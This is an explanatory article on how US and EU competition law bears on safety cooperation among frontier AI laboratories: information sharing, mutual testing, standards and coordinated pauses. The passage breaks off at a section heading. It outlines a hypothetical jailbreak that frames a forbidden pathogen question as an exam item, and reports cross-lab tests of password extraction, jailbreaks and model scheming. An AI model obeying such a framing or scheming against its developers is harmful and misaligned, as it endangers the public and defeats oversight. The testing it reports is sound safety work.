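# Competition law and frontier AI safety

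## What competition law forbids and what it compels

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, prohibits cartels and the abuse of market power. It matters for AI safety because frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete for customers. The best-known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Competition law limits what these rivals may agree among themselves, even about safety. It can also force a powerful company to open a product it would rather keep closed for security reasons.

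Suppose several laboratories each conclude that the next model they plan to build would be dangerous, perhaps because it might help an amateur break into hospital computers. None wants to give the model up while the others go ahead, so they draft a contract under which nobody trains it. A US court could hold that contract illegal, possibly without weighing the danger. In the European Union, if a phone maker lets its own AI assistant operate apps on the user's behalf, a regulator can order it to give rival assistants the same access, even if the company shut them out because it considers some of them unsafe.

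Events in 2026 resembled each case. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Within a week, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of making an illegal deal to slow down, CBS News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Two months earlier, the European Commission had ordered Google to give competing AI assistants equal access to features of its Android phone system, a decision summarised in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

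### Agreements between rivals

The main US statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade", but the Supreme Court settled long ago that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints. Read literally, Section 1 would ban even an agreement between two people to form a partnership, because they would stop competing with each other, an example the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses in its guide to the law. Much of the later law concerns how courts decide which restraints are unreasonable.

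Courts are most suspicious of horizontal agreements, which are agreements between competitors. They apply the per se rule to a few kinds: the agreement is illegal without proof of its effects, and the defendants may not offer a justification. The rule covers price fixing, bid rigging and market division. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead (2025) points out that it ordinarily also covers agreements to limit output, the category that matters most for safety. Felstead also shows how well-meant arrangements could fall under the rule. Two laboratories might agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both can keep paying for safety research, which would be price fixing. Or one might take business customers and the other consumers to avoid duplicated effort, which would be market division. Good motives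 would not make either agreement legal.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. The FTC calls this a "fact-intensive inquiry" into the purpose and effect of the dealings. Courts use a shorter version, "quick look" review, for arrangements whose harm would be plain to anyone with a rudimentary grasp of economics. Most US antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason, and defendants have a real chance of winning them. But the benefits must be competitive ones, such as a better product or one that reaches buyers sooner. A lower chance of catastrophe is not obviously a benefit of that kind, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks it far from certain that a court would accept it as one. A safety agreement therefore has to avoid the per se rule and then show a benefit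 the court is willing to weigh.

A limit on competition can escape the per se rule if the firms show that it is an ancillary restraint, meaning that a legitimate joint project needs it and it goes no further than the project requires. The opposite is a "naked" restraint, a term that an archived FTC guide, *Illegal Business Practices*, applies to price agreements with no reasonable relation to the firms' business operations. Suppose two laboratories test each other's unreleased models for dangerous behaviour, and each promises not to copy what it sees. That promise limits competition a little, but neither laboratory would hand over a model without it. A further promise that neither will release anything before June would not help the tests, and a court would probably treat it as a separate agreement to hold back output.

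Hua and Belfield (2021) explain in *AI & Antitrust* that the European counterpart of section 1 is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements between companies that restrict or distort competition, and its third exempts agreements with offsetting efficiencies. Article 101 applies to companies that do business in the EU, wherever they are headquartered, so it can cover a contract that two Californian laboratories sign in San Francisco.

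### The same decision, alone or together

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks, according to a second essay by Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay describes the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral". StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the passage about the delay on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

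Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements between two or more parties. A laboratory that unilaterally delays a model has made no contract and joined no conspiracy, so the section does not apply, even if the delay annoys its customers. If Anthropic and OpenAI had promised each other the same six-week delay, their models might have come out on the same dates as they did, but the companies would have made an agreement between competitors to hold back their products.

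Competition law distinguishes between a laboratory slowing down alone and competitors agreeing to slow down because it exists to protect the pressure to compete that comes from the fear of losing customers. A laboratory that slows down alone risks losing customers to its competitors, and Amodei estimates that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If the competitors have promised to slow down too, those customers have nowhere better to go.

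An agreement does not have to be signed to be illegal. In criminal cases, the Justice Department's manual requires an "agreement, understanding or meeting of the minds" between at least two competitors, in a passage that Felstead quotes. The agreement is itself the offence, even if nobody acts on it. Parallel behaviour alone is not enough. Firms in a concentrated market watch each other and adapt, and courts have declined to treat that as a conspiracy; the usual citation is the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*. So a laboratory that reads about a rival's pause and independently decides to pause too should not be liable.

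Public offers are harder to classify. In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, published an essay stating that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. A court may have to decide questions such as whether a rival who replies warmly to such an offer has accepted it. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit built their complaint from the companies' public statements.

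A pause by one company is lawful but does less good than a joint one. In the same essay, which Felstead discusses, Anthropic concedes that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. A statute requiring every laboratory to stop at a given danger level would remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but in June 2026 Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

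### When one company's decision is enough

A firm acting alone can also break competition law. Section 2 of the Sherman Act outlaws monopolisation and attempts at it, and Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Both provisions concern firms with market power, which is roughly the ability to profitably charge more or offer less than competition would allow. Having such power is lawful, but in the FTC's summary, a firm may not gain or keep a dominant position by excluding competitors.

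The provisions matter for safety when a company refuses somebody access. A laboratory might sell a model that is very good at finding software flaws only to security firms it has vetted, a practice called restricted release. A laboratory without market power may choose its customers in this way. If the laboratory were dominant, a firm it turned away could allege abuse, and the courts would then apply their tests for when a dominant firm must supply its rivals.

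Abuse cases are slow because the Commission must show that the company is dominant in some market and that its conduct was abusive, and the company can contest each point for years. The Commission issued a decision against Google over its Android practices in 2018, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed a fine of €4.125 billion only on 2 July 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising.

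The Digital Markets Act, an EU regulation for the largest platforms, imposes duties without requiring anyone to prove dominance or abuse. The European Commission first designates a company as a gatekeeper because businesses depend on its platform to reach users, and a fixed list of duties then applies to the designated services. The Commission designated Android, Google Search, Chrome and several other Google services in September 2023, and Google has had to comply in full since March 2024. Article 6(7) requires interoperability, which means that other firms' products must be able to work with the gatekeeper's own. According to the Commission, Google must therefore give competing AI services the same access to Android's features that Google's own services have.

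The Commission can spell out such a duty in a specification decision, which binds the gatekeeper but does not find a breach or impose a fine. It investigates non-compliance in a separate procedure. The Android proceeding took under six months, from 27 January to 16 July 2026, although Google may still challenge the result in court. Under the Act, access is the starting point, and the security argument is about the conditions of that access. For example, five of the Android features are open only under a certification regime that Google itself administers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026).

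### Who enforces the rules, and what they can impose

In the United States, the Justice Department and the FTC share civil enforcement, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. The FTC acts under its own statute, the Federal Trade Commission Act, whose ban on "unfair methods of competition" covers everything the Sherman Act prohibits and some other conduct. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' antitrust laws. Private businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits.

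The maximum criminal penalties under the Sherman Act are ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for an individual, and a $100 million fine for a corporation. Courts can exceed those fines, up to twice the conspirators' gain or twice the victims' loss. The Department of Justice generally reserves criminal charges under section 1 for per se offences such as price fixing. Prosecutors seem unlikely to prosecute a safety pact that its members announced openly, though if it were classed as a per se offence, it would be the kind of agreement they generally choose to charge.

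Civil liability is the more realistic worry. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets injured parties recover three times their losses (treble damages) and obtain a court order against the practice. If a million subscribers each proved a loss of $50, the defendants would owe $150 million. A friendly administration in Washington cannot remove this risk, because states and private plaintiffs can still sue even if the Justice Department does not. Felstead imagines a laboratory's general counsel asking whether the company wants to spend years in such litigation, even if it might win.

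In the EU, the Commission and the national competition authorities both apply Articles 101 and 102, while the Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act. Fines for breaches of competition law can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Hua and Belfield warn that private claims can be larger. They cite a British suit for £14 billion against Mastercard on behalf of 46 million consumers, which followed a Commission decision that imposed no fine. The parties later settled for £200 million, so the sums claimed in such suits can overstate what companies end up paying.

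### Which safety practices the law can touch

Laboratories could share information about risks, such as reports of a model that deceived its testers. They could test each other's models or design tests together. They could agree on common thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release. They could also agree on a coordinated slowdown, in which all of them pause or advance more slowly than each would alone. A single company could restrict the release of a model, or limit what other firms' products may do when they connect to its own. The table shows which rule applies first to each practice.

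| Practice | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing risk information | Section 1, normally the rule of reason | Article 101 |
| Joint or mutual testing | Section 1, normally the rule of reason | Article 101 |
| Common safety thresholds | Section 1; rule of reason for a technical standard, more danger if members promise to stop at the threshold | Article 101 |
| Coordinated slowdown | Section 1, with a serious risk of the per se rule | Article 101 |
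| Restricted release | Section 2 if one firm with market power decides alone; section 1 if rivals agree on it | Article 102 if a dominant firm decides alone; Article 101 if rivals agree on it |
| Limits on connected products | Section 2, for a firm with market power | Article 102 for a dominant firm; Digital Markets Act for a gatekeeper |

The slowdown carries much more antitrust risk than the other rows in the table. Felstead doubts that mutual testing, incident reports or joint work on models would raise serious antitrust concerns, and expects courts to uphold most such cooperation under the rule of reason. Hua and Belfield reviewed fourteen forms of cooperation under EU law and reached a similar view of cooperation that companies structure carefully.

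The rows also overlap in practice. Engineers from two laboratories who meet to compare a dangerous capability will want to know when the other company's model is due out, because that determines how urgent the problem is. But release dates are also commercially sensitive, and rivals who know each other's dates can more easily slow down together without agreeing to.

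## Sharing risk information, testing rivals' models and writing common standards

Engineers from rival laboratories can discuss a dangerous capability without breaking US law, but their legal risk under section 1 of the Sherman Act depends mostly on which facts they exchange. An exchange can serve as evidence of a hidden agreement. For example, if two laboratories swap launch dates in March and both then launch three months late, a jury may infer that they arranged the delay. An exchange can also be illegal in its own right if it weakens competition, even without an agreement on prices or output. The Supreme Court condemned such an exchange in *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), in which makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the last price they had charged a particular customer. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court added that such exchanges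 are not illegal per se, because they can also make a market work better. Courts therefore judge them under the rule of reason.

### Which facts are safe to share

Sharing information raises the most concern under competition law when the recipient learns how the other company plans to compete. Felstead counts future prices, product strategies and data about particular customers as sensitive, and warns that companies collaborating on safety may end up exchanging projected release dates along with technical material. Training plans and compute budgets (the chip time a laboratory has set aside) raise the same concern. A laboratory that knows its closest rival has reserved few chips for next year can slow down or charge more with less risk.

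| What one laboratory tells another | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a model's safeguards, or a pattern of attack | Low | The recipient can repair its own model and learns little about the sender's business |
| An account of an incident or near miss | Low, if the sender removes customers' names and unreleased products | The value lies in what went wrong and how staff noticed |
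| A test method or benchmark | Low | Each laboratory still decides what to do about its results |
| What an unreleased model can do | Medium | The recipient learns how strong the next competing product will be |
| Training plans and compute budgets | High | They predict the size and timing of future models |
| Release dates | High | Each laboratory can time its launches to avoid the other's |
| Current or planned prices | Highest | Rivals can keep prices up without ever agreeing to |

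The age of the information also matters. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that exchanged data on staff salaries, a federal appeals court asked how old and how specific the data were and whether the public could see them. Old data are usually safer to share because they reveal less about a company's next move. Last year's price for a discontinued model, for example, is nearly useless to a competitor. But a year-old plan to train a much larger model may describe a product that has not come out yet.

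Aggregation, or publishing only combined figures, hides what each company did, but it works badly when there are few companies. If two laboratories together report 100 serious incidents and one had 60, it can work out that the other had 40.

In health-care guidance from 1996, the two US antitrust agencies promised not to challenge most surveys of prices or wages if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic drew on at least five providers, none of which supplied more than 25% of it. Frontier AI has so few leading companies that many statistics would fail the last condition. Both agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, and a Justice Department official argued that machine learning can extract commercial value from old, aggregated data.

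A neutral intermediary can remove names and dates, decide who needs a warning, and keep a record of what it passed on. It offers no protection if it simply forwards the sensitive facts. In the Exxon case, the companies used an outside consultant to process the salary data, and the court still allowed the claim to go ahead.

### A jailbreak report with a launch date in it

Suppose an engineer at laboratory A finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The prompt presents a forbidden question about pathogens as part of a school exam. It works in 80 of 100 attempts on A's current model and in 65 of 100 on the unreleased successor. The engineer suspects that laboratory B's models have the same weakness, and drafts an email to a friend there with the prompt, both success rates, a possible fix, and a remark that A has to patch the flaw before it launches the successor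 on 14 March.

The prompt, the fix and the figure for the current model are low risk, because B can use them to protect its own customers and learns almost nothing from them about A's plans. The launch date is a bigger problem. If B was rushing to release a competing model in February because it feared that A would release first, B now knows it can take another month. The success rate for the successor is a lesser problem, but it does reveal that the model exists and is far enough along to test.

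A single date mentioned in passing would not prove a conspiracy, but if B's launch then slipped to mid-March, a plaintiff's lawyer would present the email to the jury as leading evidence of one.

A can avoid most of this by deleting the launch date and the successor's results from the email and marking the flaw as severe. If B needs a deadline, A can name the day on which it will publish the jailbreak, as security researchers routinely do with software flaws, and choose a day unrelated to the launch. A should also send the message to B's security team and keep it away from the people who schedule releases. With the results deleted, B no longer learns that the flaw survived into a new generation of models, which may be the most interesting scientific fact in the message, but A could share that after the launch.

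No amount of editing would rescue an agreement that neither company would launch until both had fixed the flaw.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Laboratories already have an intermediary for such reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the agreement's scope as "deliberately narrow". Members may share information about flaws in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with biological weapons or act autonomously.

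The agreement also limits recipients to nine kinds of use, all tied to safety and security, including improving safeguards, designing safety evaluations and preparing for incidents. A member could use a jailbreak of a rival's model to strengthen its own, but presumably not to persuade the rival's customers to switch. These limits help under the rule of reason because they make it harder to argue that the safety purpose is a pretext.

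The Forum's lawyers and engineers also built what it calls legal and technical architecture to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Felstead noted in 2025 that the public knew very little about how the sharing worked, and the Forum has since published categories and general results but few details. In its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

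"Capabilities of concern" is probably the most delicate category. A warning that models of a certain kind have begun to find serious software flaws on their own is useful to every developer, but if it concerns an unreleased model, competitors also learn something about a future product.

### Testing a rival's model

Safety researchers can miss problems in a model their own colleagues built, and a rival's staff may have tests that nobody in-house thought of. A court could readily count testing by rivals as a competitive benefit, since it gives customers a more reliable product.

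OpenAI and Anthropic tried such an exchange in the summer of 2025. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their findings. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini). It used Anthropic's public API, the interface through which outside programs send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards because these would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI let the Claude models reason before answering in most tests, and repeated some with reasoning switched off.

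One group of tests measured whether a model puts its developer's instructions ahead of a user's. OpenAI hid a password in the developer's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it, for example by asking for a poem whose first letters spelled the password. Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for hallucination, meaning confident false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more wrong answers. OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model deceives people or works covertly against their instructions. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming overall, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it.

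According to OpenAI, Anthropic's tests showed that OpenAI's models could improve at resisting misuse and avoiding sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Some of Anthropic's scenarios covered subjects, including whistleblowing, that OpenAI had not been testing in the same way.

OpenAI warned readers against using the results as a ranking. Each company knew its own models far better than the other's, and some of OpenAI's attack prompts had been developed against its own models. The exercise still showed that two direct competitors could test each other's products, disclose unflattering results and continue to compete. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when it published the results.

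The companies tested only released models, and OpenAI's description of its methods does not explain why. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have feared regulators' attention if they collaborated on unreleased ones. This is an inference, and commercial reasons would explain the choice at least as well, because sharing an unreleased model shows a competitor what is coming. Relations were also poor. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that, in the month the companies published their results, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly breached its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

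Testing rivals' models before release matters because the results can still change what reaches the public, but it is legally harder than testing them afterwards. As Felstead points out, a competitor with access to an unreleased model may infer market-sensitive facts from it even if nobody mentions a date or a price. Laboratories could reduce the risk by keeping testers apart from product planners and reporting only safety findings. Each laboratory would also have to decide alone whether to release its model.

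Laboratories could avoid direct contact by working through a government institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Each laboratory would send the institute its model and its best tests, and the institute would run the tests on everyone's models. No laboratory would see a rival's model, and the most sensitive information would be kept from competitors. The drawback is that a fixed set of tests will often find less than an engineer who can follow up a strange answer.

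### When a safety standard is lawful

Laboratories that test each other's models soon need common definitions. If one laboratory fails a model for one successful jailbreak in a hundred attempts and another allows ten, their results mean different things. A shared test method solves this problem without requiring anyone to build or sell less, and it may help competition by letting buyers compare models. US courts normally judge such standards under the rule of reason.

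The antitrust risk comes from standards that exclude rivals. The leading case is *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988). Allied Tube was the largest US maker of steel conduit, the pipe that carries electrical wiring through buildings. Indian Head made a plastic version and asked a private fire-safety association to approve it in the next edition of its electrical code, which many state and local governments adopted into law. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, paid more than $100,000 for their fees and expenses, and had group leaders direct their votes. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

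A jury found Allied liable and awarded $3.8 million in damages before trebling. Allied argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law generally permits, but the Supreme Court ruled that this protection did not cover its conduct inside a private association. The jury had also found that Allied broke none of the association's rules and acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but Allied still lost because it had subverted the association's decision-making process. A laboratory that sincerely fears a competitor's model could lose in the same way if it packed a standards committee with its own employees.

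The Court recognised that safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and when procedural rules stop companies with a stake in the outcome from biasing the process. For AI, that would mean letting smaller developers and independent researchers take part, publishing the evidence for each requirement, and giving developers a way to appeal if they fail to meet the standard.

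A standard might require developers to monitor how customers use their models. Anthropic and OpenAI can do this because customers reach their main models through the companies' own servers. A developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot monitor their use on other people's computers. The standard would therefore exclude a class of competitors. There may be a good safety reason for it, since users can cheaply remove the safeguards trained into an open-weight model. But the committee would need evidence that monitoring prevents serious harm, and it should accept any other method that a developer can show works as well.

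A standard carries more antitrust risk when companies enforce it together. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had denied its heater a seal of approval and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court held that the complaint described a per se violation. The AI equivalent would be an agreement among cloud companies to deny computing power to any developer without a safety certificate.

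Standards bodies can themselves be liable. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for the actions of volunteers on one of its committees. The volunteers, one of whom worked for the company that dominated the market, had used an official interpretation of the society's boiler code to cast doubt on the safety of a competitor's device.

*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, considers another approach, in which the rules bind engineers rather than their employers. Professional bodies in medicine and law have ethical codes that restrict what members may do. Those codes are not exempt from antitrust law, but the Supreme Court has sometimes reviewed them under the rule of reason where it would have condemned a similar agreement among ordinary businesses outright. The paper derives three conditions for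 this treatment: a professional body must issue the rule, the rule must not directly affect prices or output, and it must aim to correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the quality of professional work.

An AI engineers' association might forbid its members to build unsafe systems, much as a medical association might forbid a dangerous procedure. The third condition looks achievable because buyers of AI cannot easily judge a model's safety. The second is harder to meet, because the ban could directly reduce output if most qualified engineers belonged to the association. The paper claims only that there is a "colorable argument" for avoiding the per se rule, and does not predict that the code would then survive. A court would also look at who controlled the association. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense of its ban on competitive bidding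 as a safety measure, and an association run by the laboratories would invite the same suspicion.

### Does antitrust fear prevent cooperation?

If most information sharing, testing and standard-setting is probably lawful, fear of antitrust law should not stop it, but laboratories have said for years that it does. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination is allowed, and told a US government agency that clearer rules would help determine whether laboratories could collaborate on safety standards. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had already warned in 2020 that even beneficial collaborations between competing laboratories could raise antitrust issues, and that a worthy goal should not become cover for practices that harm consumers.

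Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the fullest case that fear of antitrust liability discourages AI developers from working together. It reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, frequently name their in-house lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for the lack of collaboration. It also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI predicting that, without guidance or a safe harbour (a rule that protects defined conduct from liability), cautious legal teams would allow little "cooperation or communication between rank and file employees".

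Competition law could plausibly discourage engineers from sharing safety information with other companies. An engineer who wants to call a counterpart at another company has to ask a lawyer first. The lawyer needs time to learn the facts, and will be blamed if a lawsuit follows but get little credit if the call prevents an accident. A busy engineer may therefore drop the idea.

This evidence has weaknesses, because outsiders cannot check off-the-record remarks and the article's writers work through the Law Reform Institute, which supports a bill to protect such cooperation and advised its sponsors. They do acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies apart. Cybersecurity offers better evidence. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because lawyers had advised them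 that it might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies considered legitimate sharing of this kind lawful, so legal advice can apparently deter cooperation that the law permits.

Officials have given laboratories some reason for caution. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April 2026 that his staff discussed information sharing and collaboration in AI "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He was open to new approaches but declined to say whether one current collaboration was acceptable.

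That collaboration concerned distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese companies that did this in breach of their terms of service. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, later said in testimony quoted by Just Security that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

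This is the best single piece of evidence on either side. The companies cooperated, so antitrust law did not prevent cooperation outright, but they stopped at roughly the point where the legal risk rises. Sharing signs of a suspicious account resembles ordinary security work, whereas three competitors that jointly decide which customers to cut off may be organising a boycott. The caution about detection alone is harder to justify on legal grounds. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), written for a congressional hearing in June, asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under existing antitrust and export control law, especially on distillation.

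OpenAI sounded much less worried by September. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared the work to safety cooperation between airlines. This counts against the claim that laboratories cannot cooperate until Congress acts, but Lehane described the work only vaguely, and Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment. Amodei had written that coordinating on the pace of development would need a waiver, as Stan reported. The two positions are compatible if the three companies were discussing safety methods and Amodei meant a slowdown.

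On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on cryptography (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Each company also brought forward its move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) describes the joint statement as rare.

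The two companies coordinated a public warning about findings from models they had not released. The antitrust risk was low, because a warning about flawed cryptography does not restrict what either company sells, and a shared target for replacing their own encryption takes no product away from customers. The government's role probably also reassured the lawyers, since federal prosecutors would have looked odd attacking a disclosure that other federal agencies had helped to plan. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what happens when an engineer wants to warn a competitor in the course of routine work.

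Many antitrust specialists think existing law leaves enough room for safety cooperation. In November 2026, for *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation*, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them whether such cooperation needs special protection. Most rejected an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One thought that a standards organisation could address safety concerns within current law, while another recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

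Fear of antitrust law seems to slow and narrow cooperation between laboratories, especially informal contact between engineers and joint action against third parties. It has not prevented laboratories from exchanging information about flaws and threats through organised channels. Nobody has measured how much more they would share without this fear.

### Telling a legal risk from an excuse

A company with a real antitrust concern should be more cautious about some subjects than others. It would refuse to discuss release dates or prices, hesitate to discuss the abilities of unreleased models, and share jailbreaks fairly freely. A company that raises the same antitrust objection to every proposal, even a request to describe an old incident, either has poor legal advice or does not want to cooperate.

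A laboratory can publish its test methods or an account of a past failure without any agreement with a competitor. Some findings are too dangerous to publish, but many are only embarrassing or commercially useful, and a laboratory that withholds those cannot blame section 1.

Companies that want to cooperate can reduce their antitrust risk with fairly simple steps. They can use an intermediary, remove dates from reports and have a lawyer approve standard forms in advance. They can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the Department would currently challenge proposed conduct. Just Security objects that these letters often take months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. That delay is a problem for a newly discovered jailbreak, but companies planning a permanent exchange of incident reports can wait a few months for an answer. The Department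 publishes its letters, so outsiders can see who obtained one.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google found a way to share information about distillation while the law was still unclear. Distillation costs them money, because a competitor can use their models' outputs to build a cheaper substitute. If, under the same legal uncertainty, they share far less about failures that would embarrass them, commercial interest explains the difference better than antitrust law does. The Forum's published reports do not give enough detail to make this comparison. It would also be inexact, because distillation affects national security, which may make lawyers more comfortable with sharing.

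Clear guidance from the agencies would more directly test whether fear of competition law keeps laboratories from sharing risk information. If the agencies declared that exchanging jailbreaks and incident reports was lawful as long as the reports left out prices and release plans, laboratories held back by their lawyers should start sharing more within months. Some might still hesitate, because guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, but competition law alone would not explain why a laboratory shared no more than before.

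## Agreements to pause or slow development under US law

Laboratories that exchange jailbreaks and test each other's models can still race to build the next one. A coordinated slowdown would restrain that race, and a simple game shows why laboratories might want one. Laboratories A and B each choose to pause or race. Each cell of the table gives the outcome's value to A, then to B, in arbitrary units that count both profit and danger to the company itself.

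| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to race or pause. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. B faces the same payoffs, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A contract can solve it by requiring a laboratory that races while the other pauses to pay a fine of more than 1 unit, so that neither gains by breaking a joint pause.

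In a 2019 paper that Felstead quotes, Amanda Askell and colleagues described the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem of this kind. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. That fits the game, but a laboratory that simply disagreed with the letter would not have paused either.

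The same table would apply if A and B made cardboard boxes, with "pause" replaced by "charge a high price" and "race" by "undercut". A price cartel also lets its members escape a prisoner's dilemma, and it also needs a way to punish cheats. Any cartel could therefore make the same plea as laboratories that say they were trapped in a race none of them wanted.

The two agreements differ in their effects on everyone else. Moving from a race to a joint pause gains the two companies 2 units in total. Suppose customers lose 5 from the box cartel, because some pay more and others go without boxes. Society is 3 worse off. Suppose customers also lose 5 from the AI pause, because they wait longer for better models, but the pause removes a 1 in 100 chance of an accident in which outsiders would lose 1,000. The pause saves outsiders 10 on average and leaves society 7 better off. If the chance of the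 accident is only 1 in 1,000, the saving falls to 1 and the same pause leaves society 2 worse off.

A judge would therefore need an estimate of the danger, and experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten. The judge might also doubt the companies' motives. If two companies were each about to spend $5 billion on training, a joint pause would save them that money and let them sell their current models for longer.

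### How a court would analyse a pause

A plaintiff suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act must first prove an agreement, and a laboratory does not make one merely by following a rival's pause in development.

The plaintiff must then show a restraint on competition. An agreement to delay releases clearly limits output. An agreement to delay training affects the market less directly, but it reduces what customers can buy next year, and Felstead counts agreements to limit development as output restrictions. Even a short pause could delay large improvements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete independently doubles about every four months. At that rate, a six-month pause would deprive customers of models that could handle tasks almost three times as long.

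The most important question is probably whether the per se rule applies, because under that rule the laboratories could not present their evidence of danger. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court confirmed that the rule ordinarily covers limits on output. But courts sometimes decline to apply it to an unfamiliar kind of arrangement, or in an industry where competitors must agree on some restraints for the product to exist. No US court has ruled on an AI pause, so the laboratories could at least argue that such an arrangement is unfamiliar.

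Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff shows harm to competition, the defendants show a competitive benefit, and the plaintiff may reply that a milder restraint would have achieved the same benefit. A pause would obviously harm competition, and the laboratories would have difficulty identifying a benefit that qualifies as competitive.

### The engineers who would not bid

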